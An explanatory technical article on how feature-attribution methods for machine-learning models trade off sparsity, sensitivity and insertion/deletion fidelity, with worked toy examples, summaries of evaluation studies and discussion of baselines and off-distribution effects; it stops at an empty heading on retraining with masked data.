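# Trade-offs between sparsity, sensitivity and insertion/deletion fidelity in feature attributions

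## What feature attributions are and which of their qualities conflict

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its contribution to the model's output. Attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that the method computes the scores for an already trained model without changing it. When the input is an image, the scores form an image of the same size, which researchers call an attribution map, saliency map or heat map.

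A neural network can grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from a photograph of the retina. Its features are the photograph's pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, computed an attribution for such a network and found that the scores were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. They concluded that the network relies on the boundary of a lesion, because the scores were negative inside it and positive at its edge.

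A loan model has far fewer features. Suppose it gives an applicant an approval probability of 0.35, where a typical applicant gets 0.60. An attribution might assign −0.20 to existing debt, −0.10 to a short credit history and +0.05 to income. These scores add up to −0.25, the difference between the two probabilities. Not every method produces scores that add up this way, and comparing the applicant with a typical one is a choice.

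### How the main families compute scores

A toy version of the loan model shows how attribution methods differ. Its approval score is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ measures how steady the applicant's income is and $x_2$ how clean the repayment record is, both from 0 to 1. The applicant has $(1,1)$ and scores 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the same product in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* to show that attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong.

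The simplest score is the **gradient**, the partial derivative of the output with respect to each feature. It measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly. For the toy applicant, both derivatives are 1. Where the output has saturated, or levelled off, the derivative is close to zero even for a feature that mattered a great deal. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, but its gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

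**Integrated Gradients.** Sundararajan and colleagues designed this method to get around saturation. It needs a baseline $x'$, an input whose values stand in for absent features (black, the mean colour, a blur or noise, in the case of images). Write $z_t=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x$ for the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, and $\partial_i f$ for the partial derivative with respect to feature $i$. The method accumulates gradients along that line:

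$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \partial_i f(z_t)\,dt$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores then add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends of the line. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x')$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found this enough to come within 5% of the integral's value. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each of the toy applicant's features gets ½. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples exist to the original claims that Integrated Gradients is the only method with its list of good properties. The paper gives other sets of axioms that only Integrated Gradients satisfies.

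*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results. Smilkov and colleagues did this because raw gradients fluctuate. They followed the derivatives for one pixel along a short line between two images that a person cannot tell apart, and the derivatives changed significantly even though the network classified every image on the line correctly. This averaging, or smoothing, can be added to other methods too, and they also tried it with Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output averaged over the same noise. A smoothed map may therefore describe that averaged function very well and the model itself less well.

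**Occlusion and random masking.** Occlusion covers one patch of the input with a baseline value and scores the patch by how much the output falls. In the toy model, removing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores add up to 2, twice the output being explained. RISE masks many random subsets of features. A feature's score is roughly the average output over the masks that leave it visible.

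**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Switching the features one at a time from their baseline values to their actual values changes the model's output at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change at its own step, over all possible orders. Shapley values also satisfy completeness. Calculating them exactly for $d$ features takes $2^d$ evaluations, so practitioners have to approximate beyond about 20 features.

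| Method | Scores for the toy applicant | What the user has to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | nothing (an infinitely small neighbourhood) |
| SmoothGrad | 1, 1 | the amount of noise |
| Occlusion | 1, 1 | the baseline and the patch size |
| Random masking, half the features hidden on average | ½, ½ | the baseline and the share to hide |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0,0) | ½, ½ | the baseline |
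| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | ½, ½ | the baseline |

The last two rows agree only because the example is so symmetric. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

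### Why every method needs a baseline or a neighbourhood

A feature's contribution only makes sense relative to what the output would have been otherwise. Most models can't accept an input with a feature missing, so a baseline value has to take its place. Changing the toy baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ changes the Integrated Gradients scores from $(½,½)$ to $(0,1)$, although the model and the applicant are the same. The new scores explain why this applicant does better than one with an equally steady income and a bad repayment record. Both sets of scores are correct, but for different comparisons, as Sarpong and Commey stress.

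A baseline can also hide features that match it. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x_i')$ is zero for every black pixel. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for maps that multiply gradients by pixel values. If 0 encodes black, such a map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

Gradients and SmoothGrad compare the input with its neighbours, so they require a choice of neighbourhood size instead of a baseline. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad makes the scores more stable but less specific to the input. Methods that blank out features have a further problem, because an image with half its pixels missing is off-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. The output may drop because the image is unusual rather than because the missing pixels mattered.

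### Three qualities a user might want

Fidelity is how well an attribution matches the model's actual behaviour, and anyone debugging or auditing a model needs it. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and noticed that several atoms had identical scores despite different neighbours, which led them to a flaw in the network's architecture. If the attribution method had produced the pattern, they would have searched the network for a fault that wasn't there. An auditor needs fidelity to find out whether a loan model relies on an applicant's sex. Applicants need it too, because, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, if someone acts on the features in a loan explanation, the decision ought to change.

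Sensitivity is how much an attribution changes when the input barely changes, and users want it low. According to Subhash and colleagues, people assume that the explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look similar. If a bank gives two nearly identical applicants the same decision but quite different reasons, it will struggle to convince either of them. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) cites work in which minor changes to an image substantially altered a model's attribution but not its prediction. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) consider stability critical because people increasingly use attributions to decide whether to trust a model in high-stakes settings.

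Still, low sensitivity alone doesn't make an attribution good. An attribution that gives every input the same scores has zero sensitivity but is useless. Where the model's behaviour changes quickly from one input to the next, an attribution with high fidelity may have to change quickly too.

Sparsity is the degree to which an attribution concentrates its total magnitude on a few features. It is desirable because an explanation with too many influential features may be too difficult for a user to understand (*NoiseGrad*, 2021). The right amount depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list without false leads, with a scientist studying a model of protein interactions, who may accept a long list with some errors to avoid missing a discovery.

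Good scores on all three would not guarantee a useful explanation. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports user tests of attribution maps for vision models. The maps were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but helped little in complex ones.

### Words that mean several things

The literature uses "faithfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. It also has several names for low sensitivity, and Subhash and colleagues note that what one paper calls robustness another may call stability "or even fidelity". Names for the same test vary too. Removing features in order of importance is called pixel flipping for images and selectivity for tabular data, according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026).

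"Sensitivity" is the most ambiguous term. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) uses it as a synonym for the robustness of attributions, which is the meaning used above, but the term also refers to two axioms and a measure of fidelity.

| Expression | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Max-sensitivity, Sensitivity-max | The largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a given radius; lower is more stable |
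| Sensitivity(a) | An axiom: if input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score |
| Sensitivity(b) | An axiom: a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero |
| Sensitivity-n | A fidelity measure: whether the scores of any $n$ features add up to the change in output on removing them |
| Sensitivity map | The name Smilkov and colleagues use for a gradient map |

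A method can therefore satisfy the sensitivity axiom and still have high max-sensitivity. Integrated Gradients satisfies Sensitivity(a) because completeness implies it, but in *Playing the network backward* (2026) its max-sensitivity was 1.203, compared with 0.726 for SmoothGrad.

### The two claims about a conflict

Most reports of a trade-off rely on two tests of fidelity. The insertion test starts from a baseline input and puts the real features back, highest-scored first. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the model's output, and higher is better. The deletion test removes features from the real input in the same order, and there a lower area is better. The reported conflict then comes down to two separate claims:

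- (a) Sparse, selective maps gain on insertion but are more sensitive.
- (b) Low-sensitivity maps do worse on deletion.

Researchers have found evidence for and against both. The insertion half of (a) looks doubtful as a general rule, although *SSplain* (2025) supports it. Its sparse explainer did best on insertion for a dataset of small clothing pictures, while occlusion did better on deletion. However, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) concludes that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones. A plausible reason is that insertion begins with an almost empty image, so a spread-out map brings in useful secondary information early. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) similarly found that blurring a saliency map improved insertion and worsened deletion.

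On sensitivity, *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) describes a trade-off in language models, where one variant of its method gained sparsity but lost a modest amount of stability. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018), however, obtained attributions that were both sparse and stable by training the model on adversarial examples (inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors). This remedy requires changing the model, not just the attribution method.

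Claim (b) fits the results of *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), which compared methods for models that label the regions of an image. Masking whole regions gave the best deletion results, and a gradient method gave the most stable maps. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), one technique for smoother maps raised the insertion score by 2.14% and the deletion score, where higher is worse, by 11.8%. This result doesn't clearly support (b), which is about maps that stay the same when the input changes, because a map that varies gently across the image may still change with the input.

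The clearest evidence against (b) comes from *Playing the network backward*, where replacing plain gradients with SmoothGrad cut max-sensitivity from 1.448 to 0.726 and improved the pixel-flipping score from 5.91 to 5.19 (lower is better). *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) also reports a smoothing method that significantly reduces instability and keeps the fidelity of the original attribution. On tabular data, one method in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) was among the strongest on a version of the insertion test and ranked first or second on stability for all three datasets.

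Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Insertion and deletion use only the ranking of the features, as *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) points out, whereas sparsity depends on the values of the scores. If a map has no negative scores, squaring every score makes it sparser but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the insertion and deletion scores stay the same. A sparse method's performance on these two tests therefore depends on how it orders the features, not on sparsity itself. Squaring the scores can change max-sensitivity, because that measure compares values. Studies also differ in their baselines, datasets and masking thresholds, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) argues that these differences make it impossible to compare methods from different papers reliably.

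## Running insertion, deletion and other fidelity tests

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed testing attribution maps by deletion and insertion, which need only the model, the image and the map. For years, researchers had mostly judged maps by whether they matched what a person would point to, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph. Petsiuk et al. objected that this can't show what the model used. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a correct map highlights the road, but the comparison with the box counts that as an error.

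### The two algorithms

The deletion test works like this:

1. Run the model on the image and record the probability of the class in question.
2. Sort the pixels from the highest score in the map to the lowest.
3. Set the next $N$ pixels to zero, run the model again and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until every pixel is zero.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

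Insertion uses the same loop but starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image. Step 3 copies the next $N$ pixels from the original image into the blurred one, and the loop repeats until the two are identical.

If there are $n$ steps and the recorded outputs are $h_0,\dots,h_n$, the trapezoid rule gives

$$\text{area}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{h_0+h_n}{2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}h_i\right)$$

All maps of the same image share the two end values, so their scores can differ only in the sum. For a confident classifier, the area can be read roughly as a share of the pixels. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the example of an albatross photograph with a deletion score of 0.27, meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model completely stops recognizing the albatross.

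In the original experiments, Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The deletion and insertion tests ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. On one of them, ResNet50, their own RISE method came first with 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, and occlusion came last with 0.142 and 0.662. These results gave no sign of a trade-off between the two scores.

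Insertion and deletion tests are still widely used, sometimes as training targets. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps that do well on both tests, replacing the sorting step with a smooth approximation so that gradients can pass through it. A good score is weaker evidence for a method trained this way than for one designed without reference to the test.

### Settings that change the score

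Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image as the baseline for insertion and zeros for deletion. Pixels inserted into a plain canvas make a shape with sharp edges, and if the shape is oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. Starting from a blurred image mostly avoids this. Blur works less well for deletion, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

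They also noticed that a blurred canvas raises the insertion scores of all methods. The effect may be large. RISE scored 0.727 on ResNet50 with the blurred canvas, but 0.554 in *Making Sense of Dependence*, which starts insertion from a black image. RISE's deletion scores, for which both papers set pixels to zero, were much closer, at 0.108 and 0.114. The papers used different samples of images and different copies of the network, so the baseline may not explain the whole insertion gap, but insertion scores from the two papers shouldn't go in the same table.

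Changing the baseline can also change which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 methods by deletion and found that the order depended heavily on the baseline. Insertion rankings changed much less, but the researchers attribute this to off-distribution inputs, not to insertion being a better test. They also prove that the best method depends on the baseline even for linear models. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE are among the methods with the best possible deletion score. If the test adds uniform noise to a feature instead of zeroing it, plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal.

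For example, suppose $f=5x_1+x_2$ and the input is $(0.1,\,1)$. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 0.5 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 1, so $x_2$ matters more. But adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output five times as much through $x_1$, so by that measure $x_1$ matters more. The choice of baseline determines which of these effects the test measures.

**Features per step.** A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels. Removing them one at a time takes 50,177 runs of the model for each map, while removing 224 at a time takes 225. With larger steps, the order of pixels within a step doesn't affect the score. If all the pixels are removed in a single step, every map gets the same score, the average of the model's outputs before and after removal.

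Many researchers remove patches instead of single pixels, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the test's settings shift the area under the curve when patches are removed in random order. The baseline, which replaces the removed patches, mattered most (average interquartile range 0.188), followed by the number of patches (0.074) and their shape (0.037). If there is time to vary only one setting, it should therefore be the baseline.

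Some versions of the test also stop early. Hama and colleagues describe a 2016 forerunner that replaced only the first 100 blocks of 9 × 9 pixels, about a sixth of the image. A score from a shortened curve doesn't measure how the map ranks the rest of the image.

**Probability or logit.** A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. According to DEEL-AI's *API* page, which documents the attribution library Xplique, there is no consensus on which to record, and the choice affects which methods rank best. By default, Xplique uses the model's unmodified output, which for many models means logits.

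The ranking of two maps can flip when logits are converted into probabilities. Suppose that a two-class model has three features, and that deletion gives the logits 8, 3, 3, −8 with map P and 8, 7, 0, −8 with map Q. The areas under the logit curves are 2.0 for P and 2.33 for Q, so P is better. The areas under the probability curves are 0.80 for P and 0.67 for Q, so Q is better. P causes a large early drop in the logit, but a logit of 3 still means a probability of 0.95, so the probability curve barely falls at that step.

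**Signed or absolute scores.** Many maps contain negative scores, for features that push the output down. The earlier loan applicant has scores of −0.20 for debt, −0.10 for credit history and +0.05 for income. If these contributions are additive and the test sorts by signed score, deletion removes income first and debt last. The output then runs 0.35, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, with an area of 0.392. Sorting by absolute size reverses the order, so the output runs 0.35, 0.55, 0.65, 0.60 and the area is 0.558, which is worse, although the map is exactly right in both cases.

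Deletion as defined here measures how far the output falls, so it should use signed scores. Absolute scores suit a test that measures change in either direction. Maps without signs, such as those that take the absolute value of the gradient, are at a disadvantage in deletion whenever some features count against the prediction.

The loan example is also awkward because the output is higher at the baseline than at the real input. Hama and colleagues handle such cases by drawing a straight line between the two ends of the curve and measuring the area between the curve and the line. The area under the line is 0.475, so the signed order scores 0.083 and the reversed order scores −0.083. If contributions are additive, a random order scores zero on average, which makes these scores easier to interpret than the raw areas.

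### Why the two tests are not mirror images

Insertion and deletion are equivalent tests when the model's feature contributions simply add up and both tests use the same baseline. Adding the top $k$ features to the baseline then raises the output by exactly as much as removing them from the real input lowers it. At every step the two curves therefore sum to $f(x)+f(x')$, where $x$ is the real input and $x'$ is the baseline, so any map that gains on one test gains equally on the other.

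Interactions between features break this symmetry. Consider a model whose output is either 0 or 1 and never falls when a feature is added. Call a set of features *sufficient* if the output is 1 with only those features present. The insertion curve jumps to 1 as soon as the top-ranked features include one whole sufficient set. The deletion curve drops to 0 only when the removed features include at least one member of every sufficient set, because otherwise an intact set remains. If insertion needs $a$ features to get there and deletion needs $b$, out of $n$ features taken one at a time, then

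$$\text{insertion}=1-\frac{a-\tfrac12}{n},\qquad \text{deletion}=\frac{b-\tfrac12}{n}$$

Insertion therefore rewards a map for finding one set of features that suffices, and deletion rewards it for hitting every such set.

Two models, each with three features (A, B and C), show what this does to sparse maps. In the first, the evidence is redundant. The output is 1 if A is present, 0.9 if B is present without A, and 0 otherwise. For example, in a picture of a cat, A could be the face, B the tail and C a patch of carpet. The second model is a conjunction. Its output is 1 only if A and B are both present, like a bicycle detector that requires both wheels to be visible.

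For each model, we compare the sparse map $(1,0,0)$ with the denser map $(0.5,0.45,0.05)$. The sparse map gives B and C the same score, and here the software happens to rank C ahead of B.

| Model | Map and order | Outputs during insertion | Insertion | Outputs during deletion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy | sparse: A, C, B | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.833 | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.767 |
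| Redundancy | denser: A, B, C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.833 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.467 |
| Redundancy | average of all six orders | | 0.700 | | 0.700 |
| Conjunction | sparse: A, C, B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.167 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.167 |
| Conjunction | denser: A, B, C | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.500 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.167 |
| Conjunction | average of all six orders | | 0.278 | | 0.278 |

With redundant evidence, A alone brings the output to 1, so insertion can't distinguish the maps, but deletion can. The sparse map gives the tail no attribution, so the model keeps recognising the cat until the last step, and the map's deletion score is worse than the average for a random order. With the conjunction, removing A destroys the prediction regardless of what is removed next, so the deletion scores are equal, and only insertion shows that the sparse map omits half of what the model needs.

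A user who runs only one of the tests will thus miss one kind of omission completely. The kind missed depends on how the model combines evidence, which the user usually doesn't know in advance.

### Ties, and cases where no order wins both tests

The sparse map's bad results in that table come entirely from the tie. If the software had put B before C, the sparse map would have had the same order as the denser one and the same four scores. Its deletion score for the redundant model, averaged over both ways of breaking the tie, is 0.617.

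A sparse attribution map of a photograph may give most pixels a score of exactly zero. The order of those pixels then depends on the sorting routine, which may simply go from the top left corner to the bottom right. This order determines most of the insertion or deletion curve, so it can affect the result when a sparse method is compared with a dense one. It is safer to break ties at random, repeat the test several times and report the average and spread.

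Ties don't explain every conflict between the tests, though. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both present or if C and D are both present, and 0 otherwise. Inserting features in the order A, B, C, D completes a pair after two steps, which gives an insertion score of 0.625, but deleting them in that order takes three steps to break both pairs, so the deletion score is also 0.625. The order A, C, B, D breaks both pairs after two deletions, which improves deletion to 0.375 but lowers insertion to 0.375. No order gets the better score on both tests, because the top two features would have to form a pair and also come from different pairs. A correct attribution would treat all four features alike here, which is impossible in a ranking.

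### Reporting insertion minus deletion

Since each test has its own blind spot, some researchers combine them. The simplest way is to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so that higher is better. In the three-feature examples, the denser, more complete map scores 0.367 against 0.067 for the sparser one in the redundancy case, and 0.333 against 0 in the conjunction case.

The difference also has a natural zero point. Hama and colleagues prove that under a random order the expected area between the insertion and deletion curves is zero, whatever the interactions between features. A random order is equally likely to reach any subset of a given size, and removing $k$ features leaves $n-k$, so the average deletion curve is the average insertion curve reversed, and the areas under them are equal. This requires the same baseline in both tests, so it doesn't hold for the original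 recipe, which uses a blurred image for insertion and zeros for deletion.

Blücher and colleagues have a more empirical reason for combining the tests. They remove features in two orders, most influential first and least influential first. The second order is equivalent to insertion in reverse if the baseline is the same. In one comparison of three methods, they filled the gaps with pieces of random training images. Integrated Gradients ranked best when the most influential features were removed first, and worst when the least influential were. When a diffusion model (an image generator) filled the gaps instead, it ranked worst on the first test and best on the second. Their combined measure, the symmetric relevance gain, ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of replacing features. Picard and colleagues tested it with more methods and baselines and found that its rankings were not entirely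 consistent.

A combined score also hides information. In the example with two pairs, every order has a difference of exactly zero, although the orders score quite differently on the separate tests. Reporting both scores alongside the difference requires no extra computation.

People who prefer a single test disagree on which one to use. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the primary score because deletion can be misleading, since small, well-chosen changes can fool neural networks. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from the real one.

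Hama and colleagues note that an image the model assigns to another class may differ from the original in only a few pixels. Deletion towards that image will show that a few pixels decide the class, while insertion into a blurred image may show that many do. They regard both results as correct because the tests address different issues. This seems right, so the choice of test should depend on what the user wants to know about the model.

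### Sharp and spread-out maps on real images

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that the insertion and deletion tests can favour different methods. Its attribution method, HSIC, hides random patches of an image and scores each patch by how strongly the output depends statistically on whether the patch is visible. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the more accurate of HSIC's two variants beat RISE on deletion for all four networks, but RISE beat it on insertion for all four. For ResNet50, HSIC scored 0.105 on deletion and RISE 0.114, while on insertion HSIC scored 0.481 and RISE 0.554. The insertion gap is several times the reported error of about 0.01, but the deletion gap is only about twice the error of 0.003 to 0.004.

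They attribute the result to the shape of the maps, since RISE produces spread-out maps and HSIC sharper ones. That comparison alone wouldn't prove much, because the methods differ in other ways too. However, they also varied the sharpness within their own method by dividing the image into a finer or coarser grid of patches. For the network MobileNetV2, averaged over 27 runs, the results included these:

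| Grid | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

Going from the coarsest to the finest of these grids lowered the insertion score by about 15% and improved the deletion score by about 7%. Changing this one setting of one method therefore creates a trade-off between two measures of fidelity, but the trade-off doesn't involve stability.

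This can be consistent with the redundancy example, where the denser map did better on deletion, because a sharp map in their sense has fine resolution and may still give every patch a non-zero score. The sparse map in the example did worse because it left out a second source of evidence. Their photographs may also resemble the conjunction more than the redundant model. Deletion scores around 0.1 mean that the network loses the class after roughly a tenth of the image is removed, as if removing one small part were enough, though some of that drop may come from off-distribution inputs. Building the prediction up from nothing takes several parts of the object together.

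### Measures that use the size of the scores

Insertion and deletion use only the ranking of the features. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* argues that this makes their quality scores inconsistent, and proposes a variant that also checks whether the size of the attribution scores matches the model's response. The paper reports that the variant is four times more sensitive to changes in the attribution and 1.6 times less affected by changes of baseline. Two older measures ignore the ranking and test the attribution scores as numerical predictions.

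**Infidelity** comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let $\phi$ be the vector of scores and $I$ a random change that the test subtracts from the input. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the output change that the attribution predicts and the one that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top\phi-\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

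The product $I^\top\phi$ treats each score as an effect per unit of change, like a gradient. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values already measure whole contributions, so the predicted change from removing a set of features is the sum of those features' scores. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing these two kinds of map separately.

The user also has to choose the distribution of $I$. It can move the input all the way to a baseline, move a random subset of features there, or use a baseline with added noise. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information. The choice can favor one method over another, since they prove that several familiar methods are each optimal for a particular distribution.

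In the redundancy example, suppose all three features equal 1, the baseline is 0, and the test removes each of the seven non-empty subsets equally often. Removing A alone lowers the output by only 0.1, because B makes up for most of the loss, but the sparse map predicts a fall of 1. The sparse map's infidelity is 0.231, compared with 0.117 for the denser map. In the conjunction example, the corresponding values are 0.286 and 0.144. Infidelity therefore detects the missing feature in both models, while insertion and deletion each detected it in only one, and it needs no tie-breaking rule.

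Infidelity, however, depends on the scale of the map. Doubling the denser map to $(1,0.9,0.1)$ does not change its insertion and deletion scores but raises its infidelity for the redundant model from 0.117 to 0.777. Many heat maps have an arbitrary scale, so comparing their infidelity is fair only after a common rescaling.

**Faithfulness correlation** avoids this problem. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it by repeatedly setting a random subset $S$ of fixed size $k$ to the baseline and comparing two numbers, the sum of the scores in $S$ and the fall in the output. The measure is the correlation between them over many subsets:

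$$\mu_F=\operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=k}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to x'})\right)$$

Here $x_{S\to x'}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to their baseline values. Higher values of the metric are better, and multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change its value.

Subset size can determine which map scores higher, so the result of a study that reports only one size may depend on that choice. For the redundant model, with subsets of one feature, the sparse map has a correlation of 1 and the denser map 0.59. With subsets of two, the sparse map falls to 0.58 and the denser map rises to nearly 1. Single-feature subsets never remove A and B together, so they can't reveal that B is a substitute for A.

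Sampling is the other difficulty, because the number of possible subsets is enormous and the test samples only a few of them. *Making Sense of Dependence* uses a version called µFidelity, in which each subset contains 20% of the features. On ResNet50 the best methods reached only 0.230, with an error of about 0.03, so many of the differences between methods could be noise. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the input instead of their average, had the second-best insertion score of the twelve entries, 0.527, but its µFidelity was 0.021, too far below the best to be noise. Its ranking of the features was useful for rebuilding the image even though the sizes of its scores were almost useless for predicting how much the output would fall.

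### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for text

When the input is text, the features are usually tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Two common measures look at a single cut-off instead of a whole curve. Sarpong and Commey trace the names to work by DeYoung and colleagues on explanations for language tasks. Let $T$ be the $k$ highest-scored tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }T)$$

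$$\text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(T\text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when you remove the top tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when you keep only the top tokens, so lower is better, even though the name suggests the opposite. If the baseline is the same, comprehensiveness depends on one point of the deletion curve and sufficiency on one point of the insertion curve.

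Comprehensiveness and sufficiency miss the same differences between maps as the deletion and insertion curves do. With $k=2$ and C ranked before B in the sparse map, both maps of the redundant model have a perfect sufficiency of 0, but comprehensiveness is 0.1 for the sparse map and 1 for the denser one. For the conjunction, both maps have a comprehensiveness of 1, but sufficiency is 1 for the sparse map and 0 for the denser one.

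A short cut-off also favours sparse maps, because the test stops before reaching the features that the map leaves out. With $k=1$, for example, the two maps select the same feature and get identical scores on both measures, for both models. Averaging the results over several values of $k$ reduces this advantage, and averaging over every value gives nearly the same information as the full curves.

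## Checking whether a fidelity score can be trusted

Deletion, insertion and related measures attribute a fall in the model's output to lost evidence, but part of the fall may come from the altered input being off-distribution. A fidelity score combines both effects, so it can favour one kind of attribution map over another.

### Damage and lost evidence

Scattering the removed pixels strengthens one of the two causes and weakens the other. A hundred isolated black pixels have 400 sides touching the original image, while a solid 10 × 10 block has 40, so scattered removal creates ten times as many artificial edges, and image networks respond strongly to edges. But scattered removal takes away less evidence, because the neighbours of each missing pixel show roughly what was there. Whether deletion favours scattered or compact maps should therefore depend on the baseline and on how sensitive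 the model is to noise.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared attribution-guided removal with random removal, and concluded that isolated pixels and lost information both contribute to the drop. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) found a case where the damage from isolated pixels seems to dominate. It added increasing amounts of random noise to maps from Grad-CAM, a method that produces smooth, compact regions by scoring the coarse grid of a network's last convolutional layer and enlarging the result. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an ordinary removal test mostly gave the noisier maps better scores. Noise doesn't make a map more accurate, so damage from scattered pixels is the most likely explanation. This bias doesn't appear on every dataset, since the same test ranked the maps almost perfectly on Tiny-ImageNet.

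A milder baseline can instead make a map score worse. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour and found that maps tracing object edges did badly on deletion. Recolouring all the pixels along an edge changes its contrast but leaves it visible. These maps scored better when the replacement colours were random, which destroys edges more thoroughly.

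Insertion uses off-distribution images from the first step. Picard and colleagues measured the distance from each partly filled image to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score came from images close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly rewards maps whose first pixels quickly bring the image close to the training data. Connected regions probably do this better than scattered dots, which would fit the earlier finding in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* that blurring a map improves insertion scores and worsens deletion scores.

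### Gentler baselines

The removed parts of the image can be filled with something less disruptive, but Picard and colleagues tested 11 baselines and found that the existing ones either removed information or kept the image close to the training data, not both. Few were neutral, since the network usually still predicted some class with confidence even when the baseline had replaced the whole image.

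Image generators can fill deleted regions realistically, but they may put the evidence back. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, so a correct attribution map highlights the snow. A generator conditioned on the rest of the picture will replace the deleted snow with more snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the correct map gets a bad deletion score.

Picard and colleagues propose using an artificial image as the baseline, optimised so that the features entering the network's last layer are all zero. This baseline improved the trade-off in their tests, but it must be computed separately for each model, and the optimisation may not find the best image.

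### Retraining on masked data

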